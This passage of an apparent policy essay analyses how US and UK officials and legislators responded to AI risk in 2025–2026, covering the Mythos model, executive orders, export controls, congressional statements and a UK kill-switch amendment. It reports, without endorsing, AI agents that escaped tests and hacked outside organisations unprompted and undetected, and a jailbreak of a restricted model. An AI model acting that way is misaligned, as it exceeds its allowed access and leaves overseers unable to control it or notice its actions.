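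Other officials dismissed the danger itself. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collected examples, including a remark by David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, about a "doomer industrial complex" that relied on fearmongering. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

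On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had no power to limit anyone and depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

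The new centre kept those agreements and went on testing models. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. His list of risks did not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also set a standard of evidence. Officials would take a danger seriously once somebody could show it to them, and nobody could do that with an argument about future superintelligence.

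### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. According to Klare, the plan treated AI as a race for "global dominance", mainly with China, and called for removing regulatory barriers. But the contents page on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* site also lists items on evaluating AI systems and on "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers.

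The plan gave a reason that safety researchers also give: "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence*, 2025). The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was to start a programme on the problem with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, according to an encyclopedia entry, *AI Action Plan*. The plan also included measures on biosecurity. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists first a section on testing frontier models for national security risks, which the plan said might arise "in the near future".

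Insurance Journal complained that nothing in the plan dealt with AGI or superintelligence. The description is fair, though research into controlling AI systems would be useful against a superintelligence, whatever the plan called it. Ball, the plan's main staff writer, thought government should handle improbable catastrophes, and the plan is consistent with his view. The plan placed no duties on AI companies.

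Even when the administration was most dismissive of AI risk, it kept testing models and funding research on controlling them, so the change in 2026 was smaller than it seems when compared with Vance's speech.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), officials worried about models like this because they can find flaws nobody knew about, write working programs to exploit them, and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

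Anthropic let about 50 companies use the preview and wanted to raise the number to 120. Platformer reported that the White House objected on security grounds, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to search for flaws in Microsoft's products. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

The administration was in an awkward position because of its dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. By May, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others looked for ways around the ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

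That month the White House began discussing a formal review of new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

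Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest. He said future models might have to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug", in an interview quoted in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and Biden had never proposed anything so strict for AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180".

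Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local government. One of its two sources said the plan was in the works before Mythos appeared, which would mean that Mythos did not start all of the change in position. The article also described a split between economic and technology advisers, who worried that new rules would complicate the deployment of AI, and national security officials, who worried about a major cyberattack.

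### The order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of AI companies to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the cancelled version as stricter than the signed one. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identified two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and it added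 the Commerce Secretary to the officials who had to be consulted.

Sacks had by then left his White House post for an outside advisory role, but he remained influential. A source told Axios that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the arrangement voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences.

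The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the following process.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
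4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release. Nothing in this part of the order allows a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and repair them, and told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

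The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients of the law firm Skadden that a developer who doesn't join the new framework may find it harder to win government contracts. They also note that the framework has a Democratic precedent, since Biden's White House obtained voluntary promises of safety tests from the leading developers in 2023.

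The government may not be able to do much in 30 days. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) put CAISI's full-time staff at between 20 and 30. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200 under Trump. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing money and did not define "covered frontier model". It also saw the order as part of a move away from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, and towards AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

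### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence that replaced one of Biden's. He wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to have the most advanced models "without delay". He also required that any AI they adopted be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and told agencies to prioritise research on those qualities. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

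This is the closest Trump's administration has come to addressing loss of control in an official document. But the rule covers only systems the government itself uses, and the memorandum deals at least as much with control by companies. It orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on. The quarrel with Anthropic plainly shaped this provision.

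Commentators disagreed about what the memorandum meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare thought the order and the memorandum together showed a more cautious government. The memorandum's text supports all three readings, because it directs agencies both to adopt AI faster and to test it more rigorously.

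| Document | Models covered | Duties on developers | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | At first, those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Report training, security and test results | Named in the definition |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Frontier models | None | Research on control and interpretability |
| Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Those with advanced cyber abilities | None; may offer up to 30 days' access | Not mentioned |
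| Trump's memorandum, 5 June 2026 | Those used for national security | Meet the terms of government contracts | Systems must be "controllable" |

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June, within weeks of ruling out compulsory licences, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, forcing the company to shut both down. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but Anthropic presumably had to shut out all users because it couldn't check their nationality.

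Officials said they acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a hostile account of the episode in *AI #173*. He writes that Amazon told the government about the jailbreak, and that officials called Amodei and thought he did not take it seriously enough. He says the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix a piece of code, which required the model to find security flaws that a user could then exploit. Two models already on sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had easily found the same flaws.

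If that is right, the shutdown removed very little risk. Mowshowitz also argued that nobody could satisfy the government's demand for a fix, because a model that is good at writing secure code must be good at recognising insecure code. His objection is harder to dismiss than most because he worries about extinction and does not generally dislike restraints on AI.

The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Mythos had returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Sacks objected publicly, writing that Trump had said a year earlier that America would win the race by being pro-innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

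Investors and executives complained more about unpredictable regulation than about regulation itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear rules but found it hard to build "when there's a moving target". An official who can shut down a model with a phone call and a letter has, in some ways, more power over its developer than one who must follow a statute. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic case might affect companies' compliance. A developer may well hesitate to volunteer a model for inspection if the inspectors can have it withdrawn.

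### Why hacking persuaded officials

No official has explained in detail why Mythos succeeded where years of warnings about extinction had failed. The record suggests several reasons.

Officials could check for themselves whether the model had found real software flaws, because the NSA had the model and engineers who could confirm them. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is harder to test because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A sceptic such as Sacks could dismiss a warning from Anthropic as an attempt at regulatory capture, but he could hardly dismiss flaws that the government's own staff had found on the same grounds.

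Repairing flaws before attackers found them could also reduce the danger. In the expected-loss rule, both p and r are guesses for extinction, but they are easier to estimate for cyberattacks. The probability p is close to one, because criminals and foreign governments attack American computers every day. The share of the risk that the measure removes, r, is fairly easy to estimate, because a hospital or bank that repairs a flaw in time is safe from that flaw.

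No agency is responsible for preventing an AI takeover, but the NSA, CISA and the Treasury already had cybersecurity staff, and the laws against hacking were decades old. Trump's order mostly told existing agencies to do more of what they already did.

Finally, officials could act on cyber risk without contradicting anything they had said or sounding like doomers. Hackers often work for rival states, so stopping them is part of competing with China. Goldman noted that the push for evaluations was based on immediate national security risks, not the existential dangers that had worried Biden's administration.

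Politics may also have played a part. The German Marshall Fund attributed the June order to Mythos and the midterm elections, noting that voters disliked AI and that Steve Bannon, an influential Trump supporter, wanted the government to vet models. The elections are the less convincing cause. If they had been decisive, Trump should have sounded more worried about AI as November approached, but he sounded less worried.

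### The cost of losing a one-year lead

Trump's main argument against restraint is the race with China. In September 2026 he put the American lead at about a year (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). His priority was to keep that lead, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

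The argument is stronger than he made it sound. The country with the best AI may gain a lasting military advantage and set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology. If that country is China, Americans lose security, probably some freedom, and their say over how carefully anyone develops AI after that. A one-year lead is short because the best model changes every few months.

Suppose a slowdown would cut a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction by a tenth but raise the chance of losing the race by ten percentage points. It would save 820,000 lives in expectation. The slowdown would still be a mistake if losing the race were as bad as losing more than 8.2 million lives, and a president who compares AI to nuclear weapons might well think it was. If the risk of extinction is 20%, the same slowdown is a mistake only if losing the race is as bad as losing more than 1.6 billion lives. So the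 argument against a slowdown is good only if extinction is very unlikely, and the size of the lead doesn't show how likely it is.

A country with a one-year lead can also accept some delay. If every new American model had to wait 90 days, customers would always be using models about 90 days older than necessary, which is about a quarter of the lead. A 30-day wait would use up about a twelfth. The delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a company can train the next model while the government examines the last one. Trump's officials evidently thought a 30-day wait was acceptable.

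Delaying a release may even protect the lead. One way a Chinese company can catch up is distillation, or training its own model on a better model's answers, which requires access to the better model. The June memorandum directs agencies to help American companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks". The administration has been less careful to protect the lead in its policy on chip sales to China, where Sacks was a prominent supporter of looser controls.

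Sacks has a better argument on cyber risk. Axios reported that two separate evaluations had found Chinese models as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model keeps it from defenders and does little to stop attackers, who can use a Chinese one. Usage of open Chinese models was also rising, mainly because they were cheap. Such a restriction works only if the restricted model is clearly ahead, and by the summer of 2026 that was no longer certain. Trump's order partly addresses the problem by giving trusted defenders early access.

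### A change of belief or a narrow exception?

Platformer took the view that officials had learned from Mythos that the people warning about AI were broadly right, and wrote that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies. Another interpretation is that officials added AI-assisted hacking to the threats they already took seriously but did not otherwise change their views. The German Marshall Fund was closer to this position, calling the order "far from an AI regulatory U-turn".

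Hassett's comparison with drugs and the shutdown of Fable 5 are the best evidence for a change of belief. An administration that wanted only to look responsible would not have withdrawn a leading American product from the market, since doing so hurt investors and undercut its own promise of light regulation. But the reason it gave was still hacking, and its quarrel with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. The order did not include Hassett's idea. Klare writes that evidence of rogue behaviour by AI models helped change the administration's mind, but the only person he quotes on the point runs an advocacy group.

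In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and another company without being told to. This was a harder test of officials' views than Mythos, because it combined a danger they had accepted as real, AI's ability to hack, with one they had not, AI acting without instructions. An official who had drawn a general lesson about AI risk from Mythos should have found the break-in more alarming, since Mythos had only done what its users asked.

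The June order was not designed for an event like that. Its voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Even a finished framework would have given the government access to a model only shortly before outside partners received it, and the agents escaped during tests inside the company. A developer could have chosen to give the government access earlier. The order's section on crime is aimed at people who use AI to break into computers, but no person had decided to break into anything in this case.

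Seven weeks after the disclosure, Trump told a reporter who asked about extinction that he had no concerns. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) noted that two researchers at Anthropic had just warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the not-too-distant future. On 13 September, soon after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". But in the same answer he said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to Stanciuc. The next day he called the fears a hoax, attacked Amodei, and said that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

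These were remarks to the press by a president who likes to sound confident, and they don't show what his national security staff believed. But they count heavily against the idea that the administration as a whole had adopted the doomers' view. So does the June order, which "covers" a model only if it is skilled at cyber operations. The order would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers, which Biden's definition would have included.

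The narrow reading therefore fits better, with one qualification. Officials had accepted since at least the Action Plan of July 2025 that frontier models might threaten national security, so Mythos increased their attention to the danger far more than their estimate of the risk. It led the White House to go from listing the danger as something to study to working on it, in Hassett's words, "almost full-time".

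As part of the same change, the renamed institute took on a different role. Lutnick had presented it as a service to industry, but a year later it was one of the bodies the White House relied on to find out what new models could do. The administration has since renamed it again, as CAISSI, and reportedly asked the institute's staff to report to the White House. Reporting to the White House might give the institute's findings more weight, but it might also let political appointees decide which findings matter. Chowdhury raised that worry in May, when she said that evaluations could become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

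## What legislators say: counts and classifications of their statements

Several people have tried to collect what legislators say about AI and sort it into categories. The US Congress has 535 voting members, so its public record is harder to read in full than that of a president and his advisers, and a striking remark by one member is little evidence of what the others think.

### A scan of every member of Congress

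In January 2026 an analyst published a scan of public statements on AI by every sitting member of Congress, which cost a few hundred dollars to make. The analyst used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for the statements and another, GPT-4o, to score members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. On the China scale, 0 meant a member did not bring up China when discussing AI, and 100 meant China was the member's only reason for their position on AI. The analyst plotted the scores against ratings of how liberal or conservative each member is.

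- Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, about 28% of Congress.
- Roughly 20 members, or 4%, took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties.
- Most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats, though the rest of that plot looked like noise.
- Most members who discussed AI had China in mind, and the most conservative were likelier to mention nothing else.

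The analyst lists 21 people who took AGI seriously and gives a short verdict on each. This table groups the verdicts by party.

| Verdict | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about the safety of AI | 9 | 2 |
| Partly or perhaps worried | 1 | 2 |
| Mainly worried about losing to China | 1 | 6 |

Belief in AGI was spread evenly across the parties, but their concerns differed. Nearly all the Democrats on the list feared the technology itself, while most of the Republicans feared that China would get ahead. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if it did, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The exceptions included Josh Hawley, a Republican whom the analyst counted among those worried about the technology, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat whose main concern was China.

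The analyst warned that summarising beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds and that scores from a language model are noisy. Checks on many of the quotations found at least one minor mistake, and checks on some of the scores found them reasonable. These checks are much weaker than having several people score the same statements independently and reporting how often they agree.

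Some of the names on the list look doubtful. Eric Burlison of Missouri is included for calling AI one of the century's "most consequential technology transformations", which Narayanan and Kapoor could also say. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is included for recording a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. Mike Rounds of South Dakota talked about "bad guys" using AI to create pandemics, which is a catastrophic risk but doesn't require AGI. A stricter reader would count fewer than 20.

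A bigger problem is that the plots leave out the 151 members without statements, which makes Congress look more engaged than it is. Those members may be unconcerned, may never have thought about the subject, or may have discussed it only in private.

The analyst also noticed that three of the most worried members had some technical training: Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer. The analyst concluded from this that people who know the technology fear it, but three cases can't establish that without a count of the technically trained members who are not worried.

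### Later statements in Congress

On 16 April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, had "fears of 'destruction'" in its headline. The word "destruction" came from one member, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, who asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

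The report covered seven other members, and most had narrower concerns. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, William Timmons about pornographic fakes, and Yassamin Ansari about energy use and the war with Iran. John McGuire feared that a model might disobey American forces by refusing, on moral grounds, to let them kill. Burlison asked how districts could attract AI companies. Min and Maxwell Frost were gloomier, though neither spoke of extinction. Min feared "a revolution on our hands", and Frost predicted that without guardrails "the house is on fire" in ten years.

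Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then asked the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". This combination is typical of the risk-management position.

In May, 35 members of Congress wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. Their choice of official framed the issue as one of cybersecurity, a category the White House had already accepted.

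On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the Speaker of the House asking for hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Most of their argument was about hacking. They described OpenAI's break-in and three incidents, undetected by Anthropic for months, in which its models had left a test environment and hacked another organisation. They warned of harm to hospitals and banks and said Congress must act before such an incident "leads to a much larger catastrophe". A later paragraph covered mass unemployment.

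The break-in described in the letter, which reportedly went undetected for days, is close to what specialists mean by "loss of control", but the letter doesn't use that term, "extinction" or "superintelligence". It would therefore score low on a classifier based on specialists' vocabulary but high on one based on the events they worry about.

All 19 signatories were Democrats, and none had been on the January list. One of them, Ansari, had talked about energy and Iran in April. The break-in may have worried people whom earlier arguments had not reached, or the signatories may have acted out of concern about hacking and jobs.

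### What the arms-race language does

Most members who talk about AI may bring up China, but they use it to argue for different things, as the examples in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* show.

- Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, invoked the race while his committee considered letting the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries.
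- Andy Barr, also a Republican, used it to argue for more coal power.
- Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to attack Trump's chip sales to China and promote his own bill to restrict them.
- Brian Mast, a Republican, used it to support a bill that would require certain chips to have a way of verifying their location.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race "to unlock" other policies, which he said should be judged on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was also tired of talk of a race. He worried that members "just keep saying it" and asked what strategies they had.

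A high China score is therefore weak evidence of which policy a member supports, and even weaker evidence of whether that member thinks AI is dangerous. Mark Beall showed in 2025 that someone can want to win the race and still fear superintelligence. Talk of a race does make it harder to argue for slowing down, because once both parties agree that America must lead, anyone who proposes slowing down must first explain why that would not mean losing.

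### Studies of hearings, committee reports and news

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded who the witnesses were and traced the stories participants told about AI and the kinds of regulation those stories supported. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and presented alternatives to their preferred rules as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

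Her count of witnesses is easy to check, but her reading of the testimony depends more on judgement. She rejects the idea that AI models learn or understand anything, and her sympathies are with the AI-ethics camp, so another reader might classify the same passages differently. A committee's chair also influences what members discuss. Two of the six hearings were on journalism and election deepfakes, so they were unlikely to include much discussion of extinction.

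*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports on AI by state legislative committees with research papers on how people interact with computers, using the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm were mentioned in 13% of the committee reports and 57% of the papers, while misinformation was mentioned in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. Across all the categories, the differences were larger than chance alone would usually produce (chi-squared test, χ² = 40.04, p = 0.015).

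The two groups probably differ, and the gap on mass harm is large. But the papers are in the database because they discuss AI risks, so they set a high bar for comparison. State committees also have good reason to focus on schools, benefits and hiring, which states run or regulate, while weapons are mostly a federal concern. A state legislator may think a catastrophe is plausible and still leave it out of a committee report.

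*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses computer sorting of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic, along with interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies three lasting disputes: how people build AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and how people ought to use it. The third includes whether to slow down or speed up development. The study was meant to develop a theory, so it is better evidence that this dispute is widespread than of how much of the discussion it takes up.

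Two earlier studies they cite bear more directly on AI risk. Fast and Horvitz reviewed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for better healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks. These correspond closely to the doomer, accelerationist, AI-ethics and risk-management positions. Journalists were evidently presenting risk management as a view of its own, not only as a midpoint between two extremes.

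### Britain's 125 signatures

In Britain, 125 legislators had signed the same statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, collected the signatures. It began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 with about three staff.

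These figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. The writers disclose the connection and say they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

The assessment also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest at signing up politicians, but the ranking depends on which politicians are counted. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month. ControlAI signed up about three MPs a month, and reaches eight a month only if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included. In ControlAI's favour, the assessment points out that a referendum was already popular in 2011, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence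 in 2024.

The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

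Only the middle part of the statement commits a signatory to a view of the danger. The opening is a report of what other people have said, and it is true whatever the signatory thinks. A Labour MP could treat the ending as a reminder of the party's own manifesto. A signature is therefore good evidence that a politician wants binding rules and accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous, but weak evidence that the politician thinks extinction is likely or superintelligence is near.

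About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting with ControlAI. The rate excludes people who signed without a meeting. It would probably be lower among parliamentarians in general, because those who agree to a briefing on extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The politicians who attended also heard only one side. A fairer test would be to brief a random sample of MPs, with a sceptic such as Narayanan briefing some of them. But politicians avoid signing things that could embarrass them, so the nearly half who signed can't have thought the subject very disreputable.

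The total hardly changed over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters at the end of July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gave the same figure in August, with more than 30 in Canada as well.

### From signatures to the kill switch

Some signatories also raised the issue in Parliament, and the assessment counts two House of Lords debates among the campaign's results. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened one of them on 29 January 2026 by asking what plans ministers had for an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He described himself as "no Luddite", much as American officials say they are no doomers. As a precedent, he cited Baroness Warnock's committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos after 14 days, at a time when nobody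 could keep one alive for more than two days. Britain settled the rule before it needed it, and in Hunt's view the rule later helped British research. The comparison is good on timing but weaker on enforcement, because an inspector can count days far more easily than judge how intelligent a machine is.

Ministers tended to answer questions about extinction by discussing other topics. On 20 May the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked about existential risks on a par with nuclear weapons and whether voluntary agreements were enough. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his reply with existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

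The campaign's most concrete proposal was an amendment known as NC12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled to a cyber security bill in March with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it with him. It would have let ministers take power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. According to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), three things had to be true:

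1. Something had compromised an important computer network.
2. An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to it.
3. The result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A bad enough cyberattack could meet all three, so an MP could support NC12 without believing that AI might escape human control. The clause mentioned superintelligence only near the end, as a subject for reports to Parliament every six months. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggested that this could be the first definition of superintelligence in law. That is an overstatement, since the wording describes a broader class of dangerous systems "including" those that people call superintelligent.

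The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, Sobel said he would not push it to a vote. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, backed it and warned that superintelligent systems "could begin acting outside our control". The minister replied that the bill already let the government order a regulated organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Without a vote on NC12, nobody knows how many MPs would have supported it. Four months later, after the Hugging Face break-in, ministers sought a new power to inspect AI companies.

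Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI had drafted this bill too, and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban goes much further than regulation, and the signatories numbered about three quarters of ControlAI's Westminster total in May. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and the bill's second reading was set for 13 November.

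On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems and that countries must urgently unite behind that principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His wording echoes concerns about loss of control, although his own ministers had declined to support the ban.

### From public words to private beliefs

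How much can be inferred from a legislator's statement depends on how much more likely believers are to make it than others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 legislators privately think extinction from AI is a serious possibility. If 30% of them say so in public, and 5% of the others say something similar because a campaigner or journalist prompted them, then 30 believers and 45 others speak up. A legislator who speaks up therefore has a 40% chance of being a believer, up from 10%. But 70 of the 100 believers stay silent, and a silent legislator still has about an 8% chance of being one. On these invented numbers, the 151 members without statements would be only slightly less likely to be worried than Congress as a whole.

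By that standard, talk of an arms race is almost no evidence of a member's view of the danger, because nearly everyone uses it. ControlAI's signatures are weaker evidence than unprompted statements would be, because the campaigners wrote the words and asked members to sign. Republicans such as Crane and Hawley provide stronger evidence when they raise the subject, because their party's president dismisses it. The Democrats who signed the August letter risked less, since attacking AI companies and a passive Republican House suits their party anyway.

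Repeated effort is even better evidence. Sobel tabled an amendment, asked the minister for a meeting and then introduced a bill. ControlAI's drafting reduced the work involved, but backbenchers get few such opportunities, and he chose to use these on this issue.

The 48.5% rate also suggests that many silent legislators have no opinion. ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks. If about half of those who hear about it sign after a single meeting, they were probably silent more because they didn't know about the risks than because they doubted them. A view formed in one meeting may also change after the next.

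## What legislatures in the United States have done

Politicians risk little by calling AI dangerous. Voting for a law that binds AI companies is harder because it makes enemies of a rich industry, and a governor who signs one also has to answer for its effect on jobs and tax revenue. Bills, votes and vetoes are therefore a better guide than speeches to what American politicians will do about the danger. They are a less reliable guide to what those politicians believe, because legislators can vote for the same bill for unrelated reasons.

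### SB 1047 and the veto

California came close in 2024 to enacting the first American law aimed at AI catastrophes. Its legislature passed SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, who wanted to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describe the main requirements. A developer of one of the largest models would have had to:

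- send its safety plan to the state attorney general, who could hold it liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety
- be able to turn off the models it controlled
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
- pay fines linked to the cost of computing, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

If a developer spent $1 billion on computing for a model, a first violation could have cost it $100 million and the next one $300 million.

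California's SB 1047 divided both the industry and the Democratic Party. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said the bill would have stifled innovation. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

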